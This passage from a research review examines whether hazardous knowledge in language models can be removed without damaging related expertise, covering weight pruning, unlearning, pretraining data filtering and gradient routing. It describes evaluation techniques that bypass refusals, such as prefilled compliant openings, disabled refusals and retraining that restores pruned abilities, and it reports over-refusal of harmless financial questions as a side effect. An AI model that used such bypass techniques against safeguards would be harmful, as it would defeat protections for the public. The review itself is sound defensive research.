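| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% | 0.22 → 0.33 |

On three of the models, hazardous accuracy hardly moved. On Granite it fell a lot, but the damage was close to uniform, with the model losing 77% of its above-chance accuracy on hazardous security and 73% on the general exam. In the other settings too, general accuracy fell wherever hazardous accuracy fell substantially. Raising the threshold to 99% on Granite brought general accuracy back up to 43.3%, but hazardous accuracy also rose, to 33.3%.

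The projection may still have protected the subjects it was built from. Queries about cybersecurity or fraud don't activate everything a model needs for exam questions on law or physics, so an edit could avoid the directions those queries use and still damage others that the exam questions need. If so, the directions were free only with respect to ConceptGuard, and a developer would have to protect much more of the space to keep the model useful.

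Ronchetti's evidence that legitimate expertise survived is "boundary accuracy", which stayed at or above 99.4% in every run. But that measure counts compliance, not correctness, so Granite could score that high even after its general knowledge had collapsed. It also didn't distinguish the method from its control. On Qwen, Ronchetti trained an add-on in the same way but without the projection, and compliance with legitimate queries didn't fall either, so the result doesn't show that the projection preserved it.

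The control did differ in how it handled harmful queries. When asked directly, the original Qwen complied with 17.9% of them, the unprojected version with 4.2%, and the projected version with 1.5%. When a legitimate question and answer came first, the unprojected version complied with none and the projected version with 15.8%. Ronchetti suggests that unrestricted training had damaged the model's ability to process the legitimate example. Avoiding that damage would be a real benefit of the projection, but confirming it would require testing whether each version answers legitimate questions correctly.

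Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing, and doesn't claim that it erased the underlying facts. The separation scores support this reading. Qwen became much more likely to decline harmful requests while losing barely a point on the WMDP questions. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused before the edit, and still rarely refused after training on the same hazardous passages.

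## The view that harmful answering is separable but the knowledge is not

On the third of the four views, a model has some internal machinery for producing harmful answers, which researchers can find and disable, but the facts in those answers are the same ones it uses for legitimate work. A model that knows how a type of malware spreads can use that knowledge to write such malware, to tell a network administrator what to look for, or to pass an exam, and losing the first ability need not affect the other two. This view would predict what Ronchetti found in Qwen, where refusals rose and knowledge hardly changed.

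*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, April 2026) provided the main evidence for this view. The researchers later revised the paper under the title *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They present their pruning, which deletes small sets of weights, as a way to study how a model is organised, not as a safeguard for developers to use.

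### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

The team took 412 harmful requests and collected answers from a version of each model with its refusals disabled. They then estimated how much each weight $W$ contributes to those answers. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a harmful answer, setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about $-W\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial W$. The score for each weight is

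$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},$$

averaged over all the answers. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, which means that deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers.

Many of these weights also help with harmless text, since any answer needs grammar. The team therefore made a second list of the weights that matter most for 412 ordinary instructions and their answers. They removed these from the first list and set the weights left on it to zero. Deleting weights can show that they are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient.

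The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Pruning removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of Llama's eight billion. An automatic scorer rated answers from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to those that complied and supplied specific, relevant information. To get past refusals, the team wrote a compliant opening for each answer and had the model continue from there. The table shows scores before and after pruning. "Explanations" are answers to why a request is harmful.

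| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |

Two controls support the claim that these particular weights matter. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size, from the same parts of the model, changed almost nothing. Deleting the next weights in the ranking reduced harmful answering, but by less. Pruning also had not simply reduced Llama to gibberish, since the coherence of its answers to harmful requests fell only from 0.72 to 0.69 on a scale of 0 to 1. The coherence of Qwen's answers fell further, from 0.96 to 0.75.

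The reductions were smaller in a harder test, which used a separate set of requests and disabled refusals as well as starting the answers. Pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned 32-billion-parameter Qwen still scored 0.46. So the procedure finds weights that harmful answers depend on, but these models could still produce some harmful answers without them.

### Transfer between kinds of harm

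Orgad and colleagues also used answers about one kind of harm to choose which weights to prune, then tested the pruned model on another kind. They first removed any example that belonged to both kinds. For instance, when the two kinds were malware and privacy violation, they removed requests for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights chosen from malware answers also affected the model's output of instructions on physical harm, hate speech and adult content. The other pairings gave similar results.

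The best argument for the third view is that writing malware and writing hate speech require almost none of the same facts, so if deleting one set of weights impairs both, those weights probably don't store the facts about either. They more likely contribute to something harmful answers share, such as continuing an answer of a kind the model has learned to avoid.

The lists of weights support the same conclusion. Lists for two kinds of harm consistently had a higher Jaccard overlap (the share of weights common to both) with each other than with the list for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The overlap with TriviaQA was close to zero. But the procedure had already removed the weights most important for ordinary tasks. These probably include many that harmful answers and trivia share, so the figure understates the overlap.

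The lists also depend on the examples used to make them. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tested several methods of finding the weights responsible for a model's safe behaviour, including the one whose scoring rule Orgad and colleagues adapted. Across ten datasets, the overlap between the resulting lists was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, where 1 means identical lists. In one model, taking out the weights important for general usefulness reduced the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18. The study looked for weights behind safe behaviour rather than harmful answers, but its results are a reason to doubt that any one list identifies *the* mechanism.

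Activations provide some separate evidence for a common element. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained linear probes to detect many specific kinds of harm. In all but one layer of the main model, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the energy in the probes' directions, so the probes were nearly parallel. The result was similar but weaker in a second model. However, these probes measure whether a model represents a text as harmful, not whether it can write harmful text.

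An earlier version of the pruning paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, proposed that the shared weights explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In later experiments, however, pruning the harmful-answer weights only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment. Pruning weights chosen from the narrow data worked much better, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice. Harmfulness therefore seems to involve at least two mechanisms.

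### Trying to isolate factual knowledge

Orgad and colleagues repeated the procedure with factual knowledge as the target, because its success with harmful answers would mean little if it could isolate any ability. They had each model answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions, scored the weights by their contribution to those answers, and again set aside the weights important for ordinary instructions. They then pruned to varying degrees, measuring trivia accuracy and the harmfulness of the model's answers each time.

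Targeting harmful answers steeply reduced harmfulness with little loss of accuracy, whereas targeting facts reduced accuracy and harmfulness together, in a roughly linear relationship. This contrast appeared in all three models.

The third view predicts this asymmetry. A harmful answer needs facts, so removing facts degrades it, but recalling a fact doesn't require the mechanism that produces harmful answers. The result also shows that two abilities aren't necessarily independent just because their lists of weights barely overlap. The lists for harm and trivia had almost no weights in common, yet pruning the trivia weights reduced harmful answering.

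The experiment tested TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge of every kind, so it doesn't show that hazardous knowledge in particular is inseparable. Removing all general knowledge is much less selective than removing one subject. CRISP, for example, lowered scores on hazardous biology far more than on a general exam, so a single subject may be easier to isolate than factual recall as a whole. Orgad and colleagues suggest that factual recall may share basic language circuits with other abilities, and they allow that some abilities besides harmful answering could be separable.

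### Producing harm, explaining it and refusing

The table above supports, with some qualifications, the claim that a model can lose the ability to give harmful answers and still understand harm. Pruned Llama recognised every harmful request but also flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Both pruned models could explain harm only when the team had begun the answer for them. Without that start, they refused nearly every request for an explanation, whereas before pruning Llama had refused half and Qwen only 1%.

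Orgad and colleagues interpret this as a gate in front of abilities that remain largely intact. To check, they looked for the smallest run of consecutive layers in which pruning would have the full effect. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of each model. For harmful answering, a run covering a quarter of the model was never enough, and one covering half was enough only in Llama. The few weights that harmful answering depends on are therefore spread through much of the network.

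Asking a model to explain why a request is harmful is a weak test of whether it has retained its expertise. A person who knows no toxicology can explain that poisoning a water supply would kill people, and a model could pass this test after losing most of its knowledge of the subject.

### The effect of alignment training and size

Much of the separation seems to come from alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues looked for the pruning settings that most reduced each model's harmfulness within a fixed limit on lost trivia accuracy. With a limit of five percentage points, pruning removed 92% of the harmfulness of the aligned Llama-3.1-8B, but only 48% for the same model before this training.

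The team used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published copies from successive stages of training, to see when the separation appears. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered trivia accuracy by at most ten points. The last column applies only to the stages after pretraining, because they disabled refusals only in models trained to follow instructions.

| Stage of training | Answer started for the model | Refusals also disabled |
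|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | – |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation (learning which of two answers is better) | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning seemed to suppress harmful answers well, but mainly because it made the model refuse more. Most of the benefit disappeared when refusals were disabled. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), pruning impaired harmful answering even without refusals. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training first teaches the model to refuse and later reorganises the weights that produce harmful answers.

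The size of the jump depends heavily on how much accuracy the model is allowed to lose. OLMo started at 43% to 45% on trivia in these three stages, so ten points is more than a fifth of its accuracy. When the team limited the loss to a tenth of the original accuracy, the reductions with refusals disabled were 29% after supervised fine-tuning, 37% after DPO and 29% after reinforcement learning. With a limit of a fifth, they were 40%, 94% and 96%. The later stages make harmful answering more separable, but removing it also removes a noticeable amount of knowledge.

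The comparison also can't single out DPO as the cause, because each stage adds more training as well as a different kind of training. Orgad and colleagues call for a more controlled study. The Qwen models are an exception, because pruning removed over 93% of their harmfulness within the five-point limit even before alignment training. These models already refused 40% to 48% of the requests, and the team suspects that their pretraining data included examples of refusals.

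Separation was also clearer in larger models. In Qwen2.5 models, the team could not separate harmful answering from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion could do so only with a significant loss of general ability. Separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion. This trend is encouraging for the third view, but all of these models are small compared with the leading commercial ones, and nobody has confirmed that the trend continues at larger sizes.

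### The ripple effect

Two years earlier, *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had reported similar transfer between unrelated harms in unlearning. The researchers took 200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, trained models to unlearn the answers to 100 of them, and tested the models on the other 100. The models also lost answers that were not in the training data, which the researchers called a ripple effect.

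Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 67.8% of the unseen requests when tested with ten hand-written prompts designed to get past refusals. Training it only to refuse lowered this to 54.3%. RMU lowered it to 0.5%, and Safe Unlearning, which makes the harmful answers less likely while teaching refusals, lowered it to 0.8%. MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues call this unlearning harmful knowledge, which they define broadly as everything needed to create a harmful response. Their analysis suggests that much of what the models lost was not factual knowledge. Harmful answers often share stock openings and steps such as using a false identity. For one unseen harmful request, Safe Unlearning cut the probability of beginning with a phrase like "Here are some ways" from 0.23 to almost zero. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of a similar opening stayed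 at about 0.93. A model that no longer begins harmful answers this way may still contain all the knowledge needed to complete them.

To test whether legitimate knowledge survived, the team also had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned answers. After Safe Unlearning, Llama still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them, and a second model, Mistral-7B, to 99%. These figures are weaker support for the third view than they may seem, because the questions were only loosely related to the harmful ones. One example paired a request for malware with a question about how to test and distribute a program. Another paired a plan to contaminate a city's water with a question about how a water supply works. A model could answer both questions without any expertise in security or microbiology.

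Other results were less favourable. After Safe Unlearning, Llama's refusal rate on 250 harmless questions worded to resemble dangerous ones rose from 4.0% to 29.6%, and Mistral's rose from 2.8% to 7.2%. The ripple effect was also weaker for requests whose harmfulness depends on context, such as Zhang and colleagues' example of building a chemical sprayer. Much dual-use work in biology and security is likewise innocent or dangerous depending on its purpose.

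### A search for separate directions that failed

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in a model's weights that concern only safety. They compared how the weights change when a model undergoes alignment training, learns to give harmful answers, or learns mathematics. The changes from learning to give harmful answers and from learning mathematics overlapped most. If safety had its own directions, the strongest overlap should have been between alignment training and learning to give harmful answers, because both alter how safely the model behaves.

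They then trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and removed the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions of alignment training. This reduced harmfulness and mathematical skill together. Activations did not separate harmful content from mathematics any more clearly, since those for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for mathematics problems.

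This study and the pruning study tested for different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the broad directions that account for most of a weight change. Tens of thousands of individual weights scattered through a network might barely affect that comparison. Ponkshe and colleagues also used small models, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, and Orgad and colleagues found little or no clean separation in models towards the lower end of that range. Most likely, harmful answering depends on some specific weights, but no region of the model is used only for it.

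### Whether neighbouring expertise survives

None of these experiments measured the expertise closest to hazardous knowledge. Orgad and colleagues tested pruned models on trivia, reasoning, mathematics, general exams and programming. Programming comes closest because it is related to malware, and the models largely kept that ability. The tests did not include WMDP, and the paper gives no separate scores for virology or computer security. The five harm categories used to evaluate pruning included malware but not biology.

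The team did test one neighbouring subject, financial advice. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, but most questions about money are harmless. After pruning, Llama's refusal rate on harmless financial questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%, and the share it answered at length fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The Qwen models mostly kept answering, but they began to apologise first, which neither had done before pruning. The 14-billion-parameter model did so in 73.0% of cases and the 32-billion-parameter model in 45.9%.

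These refusals show that the mechanism for harmful answers is not cleanly separate from legitimate use of the same subject, though they don't show that Llama lost its knowledge of finance. Orgad and colleagues conclude that this mechanism is closely tied to the topics a model has learned to refuse. If so, virology and security are probably among the subjects where pruning would reduce usefulness most, because models learn to refuse many requests about them.

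There is better evidence that the knowledge behind harmful answers remained. Further training on a small set of harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' ability to give such answers. A set that small could not have taught the models the answers to the separate test requests, so most of the knowledge in their answers must already have been in the weights. But the recovery was incomplete, and a language model judge rated the restored answers as less useful to a malicious user than those of unpruned models given the same training. Pruning may have destroyed some knowledge, or the further training may not have fully repaired the models' ability to use it. Asking the pruned models WMDP questions before any further training would help distinguish these possibilities.

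## The view that training decides how much is shared

The fourth view is that the overlap between hazardous knowledge and neighbouring expertise depends on the subject, on which texts a developer trains the model on, and on which weights those texts can change. Two earlier results suggest this. The hardest concepts to separate in ConceptGuard differed between models, and Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answering became easier to isolate after alignment training. Better evidence comes from researchers who trained models from scratch and either left out certain texts or confined what the model learned from them to weights they could later delete.

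### Leaving the hazardous texts out

Pretraining data filtering, a safeguard that removes documents before a model trains on them, is also a useful test of the one-body view. A filtered model can learn only from the remaining documents, so if it still answers hazardous questions, either the filter missed some hazardous documents or the legitimate ones were enough for it to learn the answers. If the model gets worse at legitimate subjects, a crude edit to its weights can't be the reason.

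O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To build their filters, they used a language model to extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP biology forget set, and kept 6,178 of the terms as a blocklist. The strong filter removed any document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the web pages used for most of the training and 9% of the documents used in a shorter final stage. The weak filter treated the web pages the same way, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a trained classifier and removed only those the classifier also labelled hazardous, or about 5%.

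The table shows two tests of hazardous biology. In the first, the model sees each question with all four options, and the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rates each answer without seeing the others, which makes guessing harder. Chance is 25% on both.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology (options shown) | Hazardous biology (answers rated separately) | General subjects (MMLU) |
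|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

When each answer was rated separately, the strong filter reduced the model's accuracy to chance. When the options were shown, both filtered models kept at least half of their above-chance accuracy, which could come from general biology knowledge, hazardous facts that slipped through the filter, or skill at multiple-choice tests. The filtered models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, as one would expect if the knowledge was absent and not just suppressed.

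The harm to legitimate biology is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues call the effects on general abilities minor, but they give the scores for high-school and college biology only in a chart. They left virology and medical genetics out of that test because both overlap heavily with WMDP. This is reasonable if virology counts as part of the target, but what happens to ordinary virology is the point on which the four views disagree.

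### How overlap in the texts becomes a cost

A filter has to identify hazardous documents by their wording, which is largely that of ordinary biology. A random sample of the blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "Taq DNA polymerase", a common laboratory enzyme.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on labelled documents, about 36% of them hazardous. It caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. It must therefore also have flagged about 69% of the harmless documents. The test was hard because many of the harmless documents were biology papers or web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so the error rate on ordinary web text must be far lower. Still, a developer who uses the blocklist to catch 98% of hazardous documents has to discard more harmless text than hazardous text.

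Adding the classifier helped, but the filter was still imprecise. The team looked at a few random documents that the weak filter had removed in the final stage, including a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B, an encyclopaedia entry on combining antibiotics, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and an article about a cancelled basketball tournament. Removing the basketball article takes little virology out of the training data, but the hepatitis study contains legitimate expertise closely related to the hazardous knowledge.

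Some of this waste was deliberate. The team preferred to remove too much, so they set the classifier to reject a document if any part of it had even about a 1% probability of being hazardous. If they had set the threshold at 50% and used the classifier throughout training, the filter would have removed only 0.9% of the web pages and 2% of the later documents. O'Brien and colleagues regard imprecise classification as an engineering problem, not an inherent limit of filtering. They are probably right about documents on basketball, but this is less obvious for papers on hepatitis, where two experts might disagree on whether a paper belongs in the training data.

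Anthropic found the same trade-off in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scored each document for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models with and without the documents that scored above a threshold. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. They found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general exam questions, or chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. When they filtered more aggressively, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology.

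This is encouraging, but the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, and the chosen filter left two-thirds of that margin. A filter that removed most of the hazardous knowledge might also have removed knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. Chen and colleagues also had trouble defining harm. One of their classifiers, a large model given written instructions, was the best of six at sorting artificial test documents. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, accuracy on hazardous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm is too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt.

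Commercial developers also filter training data, but they publish little about the side effects. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the training data of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

### What a filtered model can still do

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lost facts but kept the ability to use them. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the WMDP forget set and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so they had evidently learned enough biology from the remaining training text to understand a specialist paper.

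This partly concedes the one-body view. A model gets the general competence it needs to understand a hazardous paper from legitimate sources, so no filter that spares those sources will remove it. A more capable model can presumably also work out more of what was filtered out. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien predicts that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

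Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into giving harmful answers and was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a model can be toxic or compliant without any precise knowledge.

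Orgad and colleagues found nearly the reverse, since they could prune away harmful answering but not factual recall. The results are compatible because pruning is applied to a trained model, while filtering changes the data used to train it. Facts that are hard to remove after training may be fairly easy to keep out beforehand. However, neither filtering study examined activations or weights. O'Brien and colleagues released their models partly so that other researchers could study how a lack of knowledge is reflected inside a network.

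### Genome models

Filtering is much easier when the data come with reliable labels. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, is a model trained on DNA to predict the next letter of a genome. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

The exclusion worked in that Evo 2 predicts the excluded kinds of genome poorly and is little use for judging how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses. It kept its abilities on bacterial genomes and human genes, including predicting which mutations cause disease. Knowledge of one large class of viruses could therefore be separated from knowledge of the cells they infect.

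But Evo 2's developers avoided having to separate dangerous virology from useful virology by excluding both. A vaccine designer needs predictions about human viruses as much as an attacker does, and some of the excluded viruses are the basis of gene therapies. Genomes are also unusually easy to filter, since databases record which organisms a virus infects. English text has no such label, and a passage about a virus can turn up in a history of medicine or a novel.

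### Gradient routing

A developer who doesn't trust the labels enough to delete documents could keep them and control where the model stores what it learns. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to do this. As the gradient travels backwards through the network, gradient routing multiplies it by a chosen number at each connection:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}.$$

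Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a unit in the network, the sum runs over the units $u$ that $v$ feeds into, and the tilde marks a gradient after this adjustment. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If $\alpha$ is 0, the connection carries no learning signal for that text, but it is still used in the prediction. A developer can steer what the model learns from each text into a chosen part of the network by using different values of $\alpha$ for different texts.

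In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues sent the learning signal for the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations. Afterwards, that number was also associated with Oregon, Sacramento and other related words, which they hadn't routed anywhere. They call this absorption. Once a region of the network has useful features for a subject, the model also uses them on related text. Those features reduce the error on that text, so training does less to build the same features elsewhere in the network.

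They then tried the method on virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "vaccine", "DNA" and "cell", and routed them to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those units.

Deletion raised loss by 1.69 on papers from the WMDP biology forget set and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so it wasn't selective. The difference between the subjects appeared only after repair. The team trained the damaged model briefly on ordinary web pages, then on two papers from the forget set to see how easily it would relearn virology. At the end, loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the hazardous papers, compared with 0.03 on the web pages. Perplexity was therefore about 20% higher on the papers and 3% higher on the web pages. Excluding the 20 routed words from the calculation barely changed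 the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

This was the first sign that localisation might work for a subject like virology, but it is weak evidence about hazards. Most of the 20 words would appear in any introductory biology course, and the team used general web pages as the comparison. They didn't measure the effect on legitimate virology or even on biology.

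### Selective gradient masking, step by step

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a later version of the same idea, to cope with badly labelled data.

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the target subject. Call these weights $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ and the others $\theta_{\text{retain}}$.
2. Sort the training text into three groups: text confidently labelled as the target subject, text confidently labelled as something else, and unlabelled text, which is usually most of it.
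3. On target text, run the whole model and compute all the gradients, then set the gradients for $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ to zero before updating. Only the reserved weights learn from this text.
4. On text confidently labelled as something else, set $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero while the model makes its predictions. The model has to manage without the reserved weights, and only the other weights learn.
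5. On unlabelled text, train as usual and let every weight learn.
6. When training ends, set $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero for good.

SGTM differs from gradient routing mainly in step 3. In gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient at the activations, which also distorted the gradient reaching earlier layers. SGTM lets the gradient pass through unchanged, then discards the unwanted updates.

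Unlabelled hazardous text is the weak point of any such scheme, because step 5 lets it change every weight. Absorption is supposed to limit the damage. To test this, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled on purpose. They measured leakage, which compares what the model still knows after the deletion with what an ordinary model would learn from a given amount of Spanish:

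$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}.$$

In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled, and the model became about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was under 1%. A filter that missed the same stories would have 100% leakage by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Even with the masks switched off, the gradients from Spanish stories fell mostly on the reserved weights, as absorption predicts.

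Spanish and English, though, are easier to separate than vaccine research and pathogen enhancement, which share much more of their vocabulary. The two languages differ in nearly every word, so a network can distinguish them within a few tokens.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned each article a topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The team reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer. They labelled all the biology articles as the target and a random tenth of the other articles as safe, and left the rest unlabelled.

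They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which often contain biology. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they saw more of the remaining text.

Because raw losses are hard to interpret, the team worked out how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, and expressed the difference as a penalty. A penalty of 38% means that ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute, and a negative penalty means that the model did better than ordinary training.

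| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

All three methods removed nearly all the biology knowledge the model would otherwise have had. SGTM removed the most, with a penalty on general subjects that the paper reports as 5% in one place and 6% in another. A similar experiment targeting military history showed the same pattern.

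The weak filter's 7% is the most useful evidence in the dispute between the views. The model trained with that filter saw every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and slightly more of that text than the ordinary model did. Nobody edited its weights, yet it still did worse on those subjects, because learning from biology articles helps a model to predict articles on medicine. Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect filter would make the effect larger, since the articles that the weak filter leaves in place still contain some biology. Training therefore can't fully decide how much is shared. Some of the overlap comes from the subjects themselves, so a developer who removes biology will lose some ability in related subjects, however cleanly the model stores what it learns.

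SGTM's 38% is harder to interpret. Shilov and colleagues correctly stress that at any given level of loss on the neighbouring subjects, SGTM had forgotten more biology than either filter, but this compares models at different points in their training. When the finished models are compared, the weak filter kept far more medicine and chemistry than SGTM and removed almost as much biology, so a developer who cared about medicine might well prefer it.

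Absorption is a likely reason for the extra loss. Most of the medical articles were unlabelled, so the model could use the reserved biology weights during training on them, which reduced the pressure to store the same facts elsewhere. Deleting those weights then removed some medical knowledge too. If so, the absorption that makes SGTM robust to hazardous text missed in labelling would also draw related legitimate knowledge into the weights that are deleted.

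### Relearning biology

To test whether the biology knowledge was really gone, the team also trained each model on an even mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model did. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, the weak filter's model needed 325, and the SGTM and strict-filter models needed 350 each.

For SGTM, those 350 steps amount to 92 million tokens of biology. The whole training set contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so the model had to relearn the subject almost from the beginning. The RMU model needed only 13 million, which suggests that much of the biology was still in its weights, as RMU's inventors had suspected.

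SGTM may have been more resistant partly because its model was slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss. SGTM still took about as long as the weak filter's model. But its loss on biology fell faster at the start, which they take as a sign that the method had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

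### From a whole science to a hazard

These results are the best evidence that a developer can choose where a model stores a subject. Wybitul and colleagues later used SGTM to vary overlap deliberately. It is much less certain how far the results apply to hazardous knowledge, mainly because the target was the whole of biology. Separating biology from medicine is a coarser task than separating dangerous virology from the rest of virology. If removing biology makes a model worse at medicine, removing dangerous virology will probably do more damage to the virology that remains.

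Labelling would also be harder. Wikipedia's topic classifier only had to recognise biology, but to reserve weights for a hazard, a developer would need to label the hazardous passages within virology, which topic labels can't separate from the rest. SGTM can tolerate labels that miss some of the target, but it is less clear that it can tolerate uncertainty about where the target ends. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and they claim only that routing could make this trade-off more efficient.

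The models were also very small. The Wikipedia model has 254 million parameters, about a twenty-seventh as many as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained, and leading commercial models are larger still. Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. Leakage fell as model size increased, which is promising, but they measured this only up to 64 million parameters and only for Spanish.

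Because such small models can't answer WMDP questions meaningfully, the team relied on loss throughout. But a model that predicts biology articles badly could still answer particular biology questions correctly. The team found that the higher loss was spread across many words, so it didn't come from a few terms the model could no longer produce. Even so, the experiment can't show what hazardous knowledge or related expertise a larger model would lose in practice.

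### Two models from one training run

Filtering produces a single model that never learned the subject, whereas SGTM could in principle provide both the complete model from before the deletion, which a developer might offer to vetted users, and the reduced model from after it.

The version of SGTM in the main Wikipedia experiment is poorly suited to this. Even before the deletion, the complete model was weak at biology, with a penalty of 85%, because so few weights were allowed to learn from the biology articles.

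Shilov and colleagues got a better balance by loosening the separation. They reserved 256 MLP units per layer instead of 64, and let biology articles also update some of the shared weights, including those that turn words into vectors. Before the deletion, this model had a penalty of 30% on biology and 3% on neighbouring subjects, and did slightly better than an ordinary model on general subjects. After the deletion, the penalty on biology rose to 88%, somewhat below the 95% that the weak filter achieved. With more sharing, the complete model performed better on biology, but more of its biology knowledge survived the deletion.

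## Does overlap cause the side effects?

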